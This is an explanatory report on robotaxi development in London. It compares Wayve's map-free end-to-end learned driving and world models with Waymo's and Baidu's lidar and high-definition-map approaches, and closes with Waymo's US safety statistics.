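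The supervised service has only 15 cars, compared with 45,000 other drivers on Uber's app, which is too few to show whether robotaxis add traffic. A larger fleet's effect would depend on which trips it replaced. A robotaxi that takes a passenger ten kilometres and then drives five kilometres empty to the next one adds 15 kilometres of traffic if the passenger would otherwise have caught a bus. If it replaces an Uber that would have driven the same empty distance, it adds none. Ableman himself thought there was time to set the rules, because the technology is still too expensive for companies to put large numbers of cars on the streets. Andy Lord, who runs TfL, has warned that London will permit driverless cars only if they don't increase congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* (2026). To check that, TfL would need the companies' mileage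 records. Wright (2026) notes in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that the committee wants monitoring of empty miles to be compulsory.

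## How does Wayve's system drive without a detailed map?

Wayve's software learned to drive from recordings of people driving in London and many other places. Engineers call this end-to-end learning because a single neural network turns sensor data into a driving plan. According to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Alex Kendall, most self-driving software when he co-founded Wayve in 2017 consisted of huge hand-written programs that tried to cover every awkward case, such as a double-parked car. People who have passed many double-parked cars can usually get round another on an unfamiliar street, and Wayve's method depends on a network being able to do the same.

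### From camera images to a planned path

Many times a second, the network takes in the latest camera images and radar readings, the car's speed and the next part of the route. From these it produces a short path, which is a list of places where the car should be over the next few seconds. For example, a path with a point every half-second for three seconds would have six points, and at a steady 20 mph the last would be 27 metres ahead. Simpler control software can then steer, accelerate and brake to follow the path. The network replaces each path long before the car reaches the end of it.

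To train the network, engineers give it a recorded moment from a trip with a human at the wheel, and compare its path with what the driver did next. The basic measure of the gap is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖f(oᵢ, rᵢ; θ)ₖ − yᵢₖ‖²

N is the number of recorded moments, and i labels one of them. For that moment, oᵢ is the sensor data, rᵢ is the route, and yᵢₖ is where the human driver's car was at the time of point k. f is the network, and θ is its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The double bars mean distance in metres, and the Σs mean adding up, first over the points of a path and then over all the moments. The result, L, is the loss.

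A point half a metre out adds 0.25 to the sum for its path, while a point two metres out adds 4, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Training software calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many times with new examples. Wayve probably uses a more elaborate loss to train its current software, but does not appear to have published it.

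The basic loss fails when a driver has two good options. On a street with cars parked along both sides, half of the recorded drivers might pull into a gap on the left to let a van through, while the other half carry on to a wider gap further up. The path with the lowest loss is the average of the two, which could lead into the corner of a parked car. For traffic forecasting, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of networks that predict how scenes unfold, similarly recommends spreading probability over all the feasible futures instead of penalising a model for missing the one that a camera recorded. A driving network can likewise propose several paths and give each a probability.

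A network that learns by imitating human drivers also learns their bad habits. If London drivers often enter a yellow box before their exit is clear, a network trained on all their driving will do the same. Wayve therefore has to choose whose driving to use and which moments to leave out.

### How small errors grow

A network can match human drivers closely on recordings and still drive badly. If it steers half a degree too far to the left at 20 mph, the car drifts sideways by about eight centimetres a second. Between two rows of parked cars 3.5 metres apart, a Mustang Mach-E has about 70 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would hit a wing mirror after nine seconds.

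A good driver corrects a steering error almost at once, so the recordings contain very few moments when the car is half a metre off course and heading for another vehicle's mirror. The network needs examples of these moments to learn how to recover. Without them, it may steer badly again and drift into a position even less like those in the recordings.

The cost of this can be large. Let p be the probability that a decision takes the car off the course its teachers would have followed, and T the number of decisions on a trip. If the car never recovers, every later decision is bad as well, and the expected number of bad decisions is roughly

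pT²/2

as long as pT is small. At ten decisions a second, a minute's driving has 600 of them. If p is one in 10,000, the formula gives 18 bad decisions, compared with 0.06 if each error ended immediately. Doubling the length of the trip roughly quadruples the number. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of T in this way.

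If the car instead gets back on course within a second, each error affects about ten decisions. The expected total is then about 10pT, or 0.6 in the same minute, and grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. Teaching a car to recover can therefore help more than making its first error slightly less likely.

A network can also reach a low loss by learning the wrong lesson. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes how the research group KE:SAI tried to address two such faults when it trained a small camera-only driving network. The "copycat problem" arises because drivers mostly go on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can score well by continuing its own recent motion. Such a car might stay stopped at a red light after it turns green. "Target point bias" means relying too heavily on the next point of the route and steering for it even when something is in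 the way. KE:SAI trained its network in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. The basic method therefore no longer needs a large company's budget, though developing a car that can drive unsupervised in Islington is much harder.

### Teaching the car to recover

Safety drivers provide some of the missing examples. When one takes over, the car records the situation the software got into and how a competent driver handled it. Engineers add the correction to the training data, without including the software's mistake as an example to imitate, and train the network again. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed in 2011 that repeatedly collecting expert advice on the situations a learner reaches can prevent the quadratic growth.

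Corrections become less frequent as the software improves. If 15 cars each drove 200 km a day and needed help every 50 km, they would produce 60 corrections a day. If they needed help every 10,000 km, they would produce one every three or four days, and few of those would involve the rare dangers that matter most.

In reinforcement learning, the network tries different actions and learns from a score instead of from a human's path. The score might be one point for each metre of progress and minus 1,000 for a crash. That would be dangerous, because a car that maximised its score would take a crash risk of up to one in 200 to get five metres further. The crash penalty has to be far higher, but if every close approach is also heavily penalised, the car may never pull out of a side road. Engineers have to set numerically the balance between safety and progress that human drivers strike by instinct.

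A car can't safely learn from crashes on London's streets, so most of this practice has to happen in simulation. Engineers can take a recorded street, place the car half a metre too far left, and let the network try to correct its position. The scene has to respond to the car. If the software brakes late for a simulated cyclist, the cyclist must react as a real one might rather than repeat the recorded movements.

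*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the carmaker Xiaomi tried this with a learned simulator. Its engineers trained an end-to-end driver, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. They compared it with other leading systems on 1,000 scenes kept for testing, and it drove more safely and broke fewer rules without losing much speed. This supports the method, but only in simulation. A driver can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, and those gains would disappear on a real road.

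### Wayve's early experiments

Wayve's first well-known result came from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues put one camera on a small car and let it practise on a 250-metre stretch of private road. Its score was the distance it drove before the safety driver took control. The car learned to follow the lane within a day, but the road had no traffic or junctions.

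The company then turned to imitation. For *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues trained a network on about 30 hours of human driving and tested it in simple traffic on 35 km of urban routes that were new to it. The learning was "conditional" because the network also received route instructions, such as "turn left", without which it could not have known which way to go at a junction.

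By 2022 Wayve was training networks to predict as well as to drive. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, by Anthony Hu and colleagues, introduced MILE, which learned from recorded driving how a scene would develop and what a good driver would do in it. It scored 31% higher than the previous best system in a simulated town and weather that it had not trained on. Prediction was also useful for testing, because a network that can forecast a street scene can also generate one.

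### Generating rare London scenes

A world model is a network that predicts how a street scene will unfold. Wayve released its first large one, GAIA-1, in 2023. It had nine billion parameters and trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to The Decoder. Its successor, GAIA-2, trained on nearly 14,000 hours of driving in Britain, the United States and Germany, split into about 25 million two-second clips (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

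GAIA-2 predicts what up to five cameras around a car would record next, given what they have just recorded and how the car moves. Predicting every pixel would take too much computing, so one network first compresses the video. It turns 24 frames from one camera, about a second of video, into three small grids with 384 times fewer values. A second network, the world model, predicts the next grids, and a third turns them back into video.

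Russell and colleagues train the model by adding noise to real scenes. If x is the compressed future scene and z is random noise of the same size, they mix them as

m = τx + (1 − τ)z

where τ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the real scene. The direction from the noise to the scene is v = x − z. The model receives the mixture, the value of τ, the earlier frames and the car's movements, and estimates this direction. If the estimate is v̂, the loss is the average of ‖v − v̂‖². To generate a new scene, the trained model starts from pure noise and moves in its estimated direction in 50 small steps.

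To make longer videos, the model starts each new prediction from the last frames it generated. Small errors can therefore build up here too, so a simulated street may become less realistic the longer a test runs.

Testers can use GAIA-2 to generate scenes that are rare or would be dangerous to film. They can set the position and movement of other road users with three-dimensional boxes, which could be used to make a pedestrian step out from behind a van. They can also add a road user to part of a real clip without changing the rest, or turn a sunny recording into rain, night or snow. If they make the camera car swerve into oncoming traffic, the model generates what the car's cameras would record, so the driving software can practise recovering from dangerous situations.

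In one example, Russell and colleagues specified only that the car should start from rest, and the model generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. In another, they specified that the car should slow to a stop, and the model generated a London taxi ahead of it.

In these examples, the car's movement determined the traffic light, which is the reverse of real driving. If driving software wrongly set off at a red light in a test, a world model that had learned the same association might turn the light green and hide the mistake. GAIA-2 also accepts the state of the traffic lights as an input, so testers can guard against this by fixing the light in advance.

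Russell and colleagues judged the model by how closely its videos resemble real ones, how steady they are from frame to frame, and how well they follow instructions. They kept some areas out of the training data for evaluation, so that the model could not score well by memorising streets. These are sensible tests of video, but they do not establish whether a car that passes a test in generated video would pass the same test on the Holloway Road.

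Wayve designed GAIA-3, launched in December 2025, with that question in mind. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GAIA-2, and trained on ten times as much data. It can recreate a scene as a different car's cameras would record it, so Wayve can run the same test on its driving software for two different vehicles. Wayve told the magazine that early studies found simulated results close to real ones and that it now rejected only a fifth as many synthetic tests. That reduction is hard to interpret without a starting point, because the share of rejected tests could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

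Outside researchers are cautious about relying on such models. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves open how much realistic video improves a car's planning. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a briefing for policymakers, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Wayve is working on this problem with the University of Warwick in DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project that, according to Zenzic, aims to measure how faithful a simulation is under different driving conditions. A convincing result would compare simulated and real takeovers on the same London roads and list rare events separately, so that hours of ordinary driving did not obscure them in the results.

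### The cars' sensors and navigation map

James (2026) reports in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* that the licensed Mach-Es in London carry cameras and radar. The cameras cover all sides of the car and capture enough detail to read a sign or tell a pushchair from a shopping trolley, but the software has to infer distance from the images. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works better than cameras in the dark and in rain, but its picture is much coarser. James does not list lidar, which Waymo's cars carry.

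Wayve told Autocar that the sensors on its test Fords cost between $1,000 and $2,000, while estimates for converting a Jaguar for Waymo start at around $30,000. The comparison isn't exact, but Wayve clearly wants hardware cheap enough for ordinary cars. The same sensors may not be enough with nobody at the wheel. Wayve's next platform, Gen 3, will introduce a sensor and computer design capable of Level 4, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, so a driverless version of the London car may carry different equipment. Wayve's software can work with many combinations of sensors, and Nissan plans to include lidar in its own cars.

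Driving "without a map" usually means driving without a high-definition map, a stored model of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that is accurate to the centimetre. The car still needs a navigation map like those in a phone or satnav, because its cameras cannot see the whole route to a street five miles away. Wayve does not appear to have named its navigation map or the supplier.

A navigation map typically records which roads connect, which are one-way and where turns are banned. The software can use it to take the second left, but not to place the car within its lane, partly because satellite positions can be several metres out among tall buildings. The network has to find the lane, the kerb and the stop line from its sensors. If the route calls for a right turn and a new sign bans it, the network must follow the sign. This helps on streets where roadworks change the lanes overnight, because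 the car has no stored lane model to go out of date, but the software also has no stored record of a stop line hidden under a parked lorry or a traffic light behind a tree.

### Driving in places it has not seen

Wayve's main evidence that its network has learned general skills comes from moving it between countries. The company started tests in San Francisco at the end of 2024 and first tried the software without any American training, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. It then trained the network on 500 hours of American driving that its cars had collected over eight weeks. That is about nine hours a day, which one or two cars could manage. The network had to learn to drive on the right and to cope with different signs, lanes and laws.

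Wayve measured the result itself. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the software was "approaching" its British performance after the 500 hours, while EV Magazine reproduced a caption in which Wayve claimed it had matched that performance. Either result would be impressive, because starting again would presumably have taken far more data. But matching its British performance would not make the software ready to drive alone, since the British cars needed safety drivers too.

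Wayve's broadest claim is that in 2025 it tested one version of its software in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. In its February funding announcement, Wayve (2026) described this driving as "zero-shot", meaning that engineers did not adapt the software to any city before testing it there. The software's training data included no driving from 219 of the cities, less than ten kilometres from each of 260, and less than 100 kilometres from each of another 81.

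It is unclear whether the 260 cities include the 219. If they do, the groups add up to 341, and the training data must have included over 100 kilometres of driving from each of more than 150 cities. Wayve's definition of zero-shot rules out training on data from the new place, so the 219 cities are the clearest cases. Even on their own, they are a large and varied sample, whereas Wayve's early software had learned to drive from 30 hours of recordings.

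Wayve's announcement doesn't give the intervention rate, the distances driven or a description of the roads. A car that needed help every two kilometres could still count as having driven in all 500 cities. The tour is good evidence that the software works to some degree almost anywhere without weeks of mapping, but it is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

For London, where Wayve has driven for years, handling new situations matters more than handling new cities. A more useful test than the 500-city tour would be to leave several boroughs out of the training data, as Wayve did with some areas for GAIA-2, and compare the intervention rate there with the rate elsewhere in London. If the rates were similar, the car could probably cope with a street it had never driven. If the rate were much higher in the excluded boroughs, some of the car's apparent skill would come from knowing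 the roads.

### The dispute over inspecting learned drivers

When a hand-written program makes a mistake, engineers can often find the rule responsible. That is harder with a learned driver, because it has billions of parameters and no single one means "give way to cyclists". Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's self-driving business, told Autocar in September 2025: "Regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI." He argued that a company cannot launch a service without proving how the system works. Volkswagen is preparing robotaxis that combine AI with fixed rules, so Senger has an interest in regulators agreeing with him.

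Nissan's doubts carry more weight because it has chosen to put Wayve's software in its cars. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Waymo, which now combines end-to-end learning with rules and maps, told the same reporter that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

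Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, said that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's software also produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. Engineers could use the map to check whether the car detected a hazard, even if they cannot trace every step that led to its steering. The value of this check depends on how reliable the map is and whether it can fail at the same time as the rest of the network.

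Badrinarayanan's argument is plausible for cases like a worker's improvised hand signal, which no programmer could describe in full. It is less persuasive for a red light, because the rule is short and almost never changes, and an independent check that stops the car would be easy to understand and test. A learned driving system could have such checks and still handle subtler encounters by itself, so the choice between learning and rules is partly about where to use each.

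Code that can be inspected may also be unsafe, since a readable rule can be wrong. Even a mostly hand-written system usually relies on neural networks to recognise pedestrians. In Claims Journal's report, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick expected end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Wayve's way of handling unusual situations was one of several that might work. He expected safe driverless cars across the United States to take at least another decade and probably require new inventions.

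Khastgir's group has worked with Wayve on how to gather evidence without tracing each decision. The first step in their framework, OASISS, is to check whether the training and test data cover the conditions a car will meet, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Data for a car meant for London should include snow, even if its makers do not intend it to drive in snow, because it sometimes snows there. The next step is to check whether each condition appears in the data about as often as it does on real roads. Where the data fall short, the developer has to justify why the car is still safe.

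This would expose gaps in the training data, such as having no wheelchair users after dark. But a car can train on plenty of snow and still drive badly in it. Data that matches real frequencies will also contain few examples of rare dangers, so a developer would need to test those separately. Wayve helped create the framework, so an outside body would have to apply it before the results counted as independent evidence.

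Engineers can also learn why a car acted by replaying a scene and changing one thing at a time. After the takeover in Detroit, for example, they could have replayed the scene without the gesturing worker, then with the worker beckoning instead of holding up a hand. If the software planned the same path each time, it was ignoring the gesture. World models make such experiments much easier, provided that removing the worker does not change anything else in the street. A regulator could choose the changes itself and run thousands of these tests without examining the software's parameters.

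## How do Waymo and Baidu prepare their cars for a new city?

People drove Waymo's cars for their first four months on London's public roads. Waymo announced on 8 December 2025 that the cars were out, in a post that LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch* reproduced. It had planned a test area of 259 square kilometres (100 square miles), according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is about a sixth of London. The programme has gone through these stages:

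| Stage | When | Cars | Area | Published distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-course tests | By April 2026 | Not published | Private ground | None |
| Manual driving | From December 2025 | About 24 in January | 100 square miles planned | Tens of thousands of miles by April |
| Training in a simulated London | By April 2026 | None needed | Simulated streets | None |
| Software driving, with specialists | Announced 14 April 2026 | About 100 | 100 square miles | None |
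| Public service | Not open at the end of November 2026 | "A few" at first | Smaller than the test area | None |

One London Assembly page lists Waymo's London fleet as 24 cars and another Assembly document lists it as 100, probably because Waymo added cars between January and April. An April report, *London gets closer to its first robotaxi service as Waymo begins testing*, also describes about 100 Jaguars working across the full 100 square miles.

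Waymo lists 20 of London's 33 local authorities as test areas, from Ealing in the west to Barking and Dagenham in the east, and usually tests around the clock. It brought its Jaguars from the American fleet, so their steering wheels are on the left. The specialist at the wheel therefore sits on the kerb side, where it is harder to see past a van before overtaking it. The software doesn't have this problem because the car has sensors on all sides.

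Waymo does not appear to have published how far its software has driven in London. If 100 cars each covered 100 miles a day, they would have driven about 2.3 million miles between mid-April and the end of November. That would be more than enough to calculate an intervention rate, which outsiders do not have. The missing permits may not be the only obstacle to driverless rides. The Londoner attributed the wider delay to driverless taxis partly to "tech hiccups", infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall.

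### Driving every street by hand

The manual driving produced a map and gave Waymo what the company calls a "baseline of context" for training its software in a simulated London.

Collecting the raw data takes relatively little driving. London has roughly 15,000 km of road. Waymo's sixth of the city might contain 3,000 km, more than a sixth of the total, because it includes dense inner boroughs. Driving every road once in each direction would then take 6,000 km, which 24 cars covering 100 km a day could finish in two and a half days. If "tens of thousands of miles" means 30,000, Waymo's staff drove far enough to cover each road eight times in each direction.

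Collecting data on a new city's streets can disturb residents. People in Shoreditch complained that Waymo's cars kept reversing down a narrow street at night. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that the cars had been collecting data on a street where few people would ever book a ride. He said they now had enough data and were avoiding the street.

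### What a high-definition map holds

Waymo has not published its London map, but high-definition maps generally contain the same elements. They start with a three-dimensional model of everything that doesn't move, such as the road surface, kerbs, walls and lamp posts. Engineers then add the exact positions of lanes, stop lines, crossings and traffic lights. The map also records which lane leads where, which light controls which lane, the speed limit, and when a bus lane operates.

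Most of the model comes from lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the surface it hit is 30 metres away. Software works out how the car moved between sweeps, joins the sweeps together, and lines up repeated passes so that the same wall falls in the same place. It removes parked cars and pedestrians because they appear in one pass but not the next. Cameras capture details that lidar reads poorly, such as the words on a sign. Other software then marks the lanes and signals, and people usually check the result.

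Satellite positioning is too coarse to place the car on such a map, so the car compares what its lidar detects now with the stored model. For a possible position (x, y) and heading θ, the mismatch is

E(x, y, θ) = Σᵢ d(R(θ)pᵢ + (x, y))²

Here pᵢ is a lidar point measured from the car, R(θ) rotates it to match the car's heading, and d is the point's distance from the nearest surface in the map. The software tries combinations of position and heading close to its last estimate and keeps the one with the lowest E. Heading matters as much as position, since an error of half a degree misplaces a kerb 50 metres ahead by 44 centimetres.

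The car also estimates its movement from its wheels and gyroscopes. If that estimate is typically off by 20 cm and the lidar match by 10 cm, the lidar match counts four times as much, because the standard method weights each by one over the square of its error. The combined estimate is then typically off by about 9 cm. Baidu's engineers reported in 2018 that a similar system located their cars to within 5 to 10 cm in city traffic.

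Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors detect anything. The software uses the map as another input alongside the sensor data. The map is most useful in poor visibility and at complicated junctions. It also leaves more computing power for processing whatever is new or moving.

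### A lane closed overnight

Suppose Waymo's map shows two northbound lanes on a main road. At two in the morning, a contractor puts cones across the left lane to dig up a water pipe. At five, a robotaxi driving up that lane at 20 mph detects the cones 60 metres ahead, just under seven seconds away.

The cones hardly affect the car's ability to locate itself, because the buildings, kerbs and lamp posts around them still match the map. But the lanes stored in the map are now wrong, so the software has to use the car's sensors to tell which lane is open. The map still shows that the right-hand lane continues north and that the lane beyond it carries oncoming traffic, even if the road markings are worn or wet. The car then has to find a gap and move over, which a map can't help it do.

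If cones direct traffic across the centre line, any safety check that compares the car's path with the lanes on its stored map has to allow an exception. Otherwise the check would reject the only way through, and the car would stay stopped at the barrier.

The car can report the closure so that Waymo can correct the map for the other cars. But 100 cars each driving 150 km a day over 3,000 km of road would pass a given point in a given direction only about once every ten hours, so cars would often come across a closure with no warning. After the contractor leaves, cars may avoid a lane that has reopened, which wastes time but is safe.

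Road changes are more dangerous when no cones mark them. If a council reverses a one-way street and a van hides the new sign, the car's sensors may not detect anything that contradicts the map. Maps can also have gaps from the start. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled its fleet to add the alley's hard edge to the map and change the software, which had underestimated the damage a pole could do.

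### Learning in Waymo's software

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with three main parts. It was never quite accurate to say that Wayve's cars learn to drive while Waymo's follow rules, and that description is now badly out of date.

One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and is built for fast reactions. A second, trained using Google's Gemini, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Both feed a third network, the "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The decoder also produces high-definition maps, which would give the car a new map of the road to compare with the stored one. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists text prompts and the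 car's own recent history among the inputs.

Waymo's networks pass each other long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Training corrections run back through the whole chain, so an error in the car's path can change how the first network interprets lidar data. This is a central feature of end-to-end learning, the method Wayve uses. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also finds the Gemini-based part close to how Tesla and Wayve describe their systems. The fast sensor network makes Waymo's system a hybrid.

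The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to copy it. Another learned model, the Critic, searches recorded trips for poor driving. Waymo generates a better way of handling each case, retrains the software and tests it in simulation before sending it to the fleet. Its cars have now driven much further without human drivers than with them, so most of the real driving it can use for this comes from driverless trips. Nearly all of those trips were in American cities, on the right-hand side of the road. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, wrote in April that the core driving AI was "generalizing very well" in London, but gave no figures.

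### The separate safety check

Waymo's model, unlike a pure end-to-end system, also produces a plain description of the scene, which lists objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Other software can use this description to check a path before the car follows it. Suppose the model proposes a right turn that will take four seconds, while a motorcycle 25 metres away is approaching at 20 mph. The motorcycle will arrive in 2.8 seconds, so the check should reject the turn.

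Waymo describes its validation layer as a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer is partly AI, so engineers can't read all of it like a list of rules.

Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 km and the check misses one such path in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million km. But suppose half of the dangerous proposals arise because the sensor network missed an object, and the check relies on the same list of objects. The check would then let all of that half through, and the rate would rise to about one in 20,000 km. Waymo calls the checking layer independent but also says the world decoder supplies some of the signals for validation, so the model and the check may miss some of the same hazards.

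Remote operators provide another check. Panigrahi said that when a police officer arrives, a car can send an operator a question, such as whether the officer has the authority to wave it through a red light. This is a sensible way to handle the gesture problem that Wayve's car had in Detroit, as long as few cars need help at once. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation that some sat blocking junctions. Sirens and flashing lights also vary between cities, and Waymo has been training with London's emergency services.

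### Simulated streets with lidar

Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. Like Wayve's GAIA models, the model can produce rare events on demand, such as a lorry facing the wrong way across the road or an elephant. It generates lidar data as well as video, which Waymo needs because its cars rely on both.

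In simulation, engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They could take a mapped London street, close a lane and see how the software responds. They can also replay a real encounter with a different decision, for instance to see whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. This is useful on streets with room for only one car, where too much caution causes a standoff. Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for long negotiations, which are harder to simulate.

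The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene with lidar, so Waymo could in principle practise on a London street that none of its cars had visited. But the model predicts the lidar data from flat images. If it puts a kerb 20 cm from its true position, the software will practise with the wrong road layout. Waymo does not appear to have published a test of how closely driving in these scenes matches driving on real roads. Its engineering hubs in London and Oxford include simulation teams that could help run such a test.

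### What still separates Waymo from Wayve

| | Waymo in London | Wayve in London |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras and radar |
| Stored map | High-definition map | Navigation map |
| Driving software | Learned model, with a separate check on every path | Learned model that also outputs a map of safe paths |
| Preparation before the software drives in a new city | Mapping and manual driving, about four months in London | None strictly needed |

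Lidar is probably the biggest difference on the road. A car with lidar can judge the distance to a person in dark clothes without depending on a camera. Waymo cites its driverless mileage to argue that cameras alone are not enough. That mileage shows that cars with cameras, radar and lidar can work at scale, but not that cars without lidar would fail, because Waymo has not run any.

The equipment also ties Waymo to particular cars. Awan's *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London* (2026) shows the London Jaguars with the company's fifth-generation system. Popa reports that most of the cars in Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego are Ojai vans with the sixth-generation system. If Waymo brings the newer system to London, it will need to show again that the car works there.

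Mapping seems to be less of a burden than Wayve's supporters suggest. Waymo's manual stage in London lasted about 18 weeks, while the supervised stage had lasted 33 weeks by the end of November. Most of the time has gone on testing and waiting for approval, which a company without a map also has to do. Waymo also opened in four American cities within a fortnight, having spent months mapping one of them, Las Vegas, so it can evidently prepare several cities at once.

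Wayve's method would still have a large advantage for private cars. Nissan's customers will expect to drive anywhere in a country, and keeping a centimetre-scale map of every lane in Britain up to date would be expensive. A robotaxi company can choose its area and charge for every trip in it. Panigrahi said that Waymo would begin in London with a few cars in a smaller area than the one it is testing in now, then expand slowly.

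### Baidu's method and its London tests

Baidu's approach is closer to Waymo's. Its Apollo Go cars carry lidar, cameras and radar and use high-definition maps. In 2024 Baidu added ADFM, a large learned driving model. Baidu runs one of China's main navigation services, which helps it at home, but in London it has to build its map from scratch or buy one.

Baidu has far more driverless experience than Wayve. In August 2022 it won permission to charge for rides without a human driver in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing, and in October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week across its cities. Its cars have therefore driven often among delivery scooters and people who step into the road. Since late 2024 it has also tested in Hong Kong, where traffic drives on the left, as in London.

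The record is less useful for judging narrow streets. Baidu's driverless service in Wuhan began in a development zone with wide, new roads before spreading across the city. Its first driverless area in Chongqing was in Yongchuan, a district well away from the steep, tangled centre. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car in Chongqing fell into a construction pit with a passenger inside, who was unhurt. Baidu does not appear to have published the cause. A car that can miss a large hole in the road has a serious problem with roadworks, though one accident does not show how often such failures would happen.

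Baidu is far behind Waymo in London, with only supervised tests in Brent under way. Walla's *באידו מתחילה לבחון מוניות רובוטיות בלונדון* (2026), an Israeli news report, puts the fleet at dozens of cars. The headline of TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) names both Uber and Lyft as partners in the tests, but the announcement came from Freenow, Lyft's European arm. It is unclear whether Uber's part has started, and Baidu does not appear to have published how far its cars have driven in London.

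### Do maps only suit grids?

Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* and Technology Magazine's *Waymo Tackles Complexity in Urban Environments with AI* both draw the common contrast between London's streets and American grids. If Waymo's method depended on regular streets, its experience would be of little use in London.

Lidar maps a crooked lane as easily as a straight one, and a stored map is more useful at a five-way junction than at a simple crossroads. Irregular streets can also make it easier for a car to locate itself. In a long, featureless tunnel, the lidar data looks much the same ten metres further on, so the car can match it to a point on the map that is too far forwards or back. A bend, a doorway or an oddly placed wall helps the car work out its position. Complicated junctions do take staff longer to label and check.

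Evidence from existing services supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't cover streets as irregular as London's. Waymo operates in San Francisco and Atlanta, which by Boeing's measure are far from perfect grids but much more orderly than London. Waymo has also been testing in Tokyo, which has many narrow streets and left-hand traffic, but it has not been running a driverless service there.

Changes to London's streets are a bigger problem for a map than their irregular layout. If London had 300,000 sets of roadworks a year and each lasted three days, about 2,500 would be under way at any time, or one for every six kilometres of road. Many would affect only the pavement, but a ten-kilometre trip would usually pass at least one place where the street had changed. A car that could drive only where its map was correct would be of little use in London, even if the streets were laid out regularly.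 Waymo's American cities have roadworks too, so its cars must already cope with many such changes.

A correct map also doesn't determine who goes first when two cars meet between parked vans. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres on the city's streets. Map errors could cause either, but a car with an accurate map can also hesitate because it cannot predict what a van driver will do. Waymo could separate the causes by comparing its intervention rate on recently changed streets with the rate on unchanged ones. If the rates were close, map errors would not be what was limiting its cars' performance.

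## Does a safety record from American cities carry over to London?

No intervention rates are available for London, so the best figures on how safely a robotaxi drives come from Waymo's driverless cars in the United States. In April 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same places, based on 170 million driverless miles. It raised the figure to 94% in June, based on 220 million miles, and to 95% in September, based on 271 million miles to the end of June. About a third of those 271 million miles were in Phoenix, 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area and a quarter in Los Angeles. The rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

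The table gives the latest results. The "expected" column is Waymo's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo's | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
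| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

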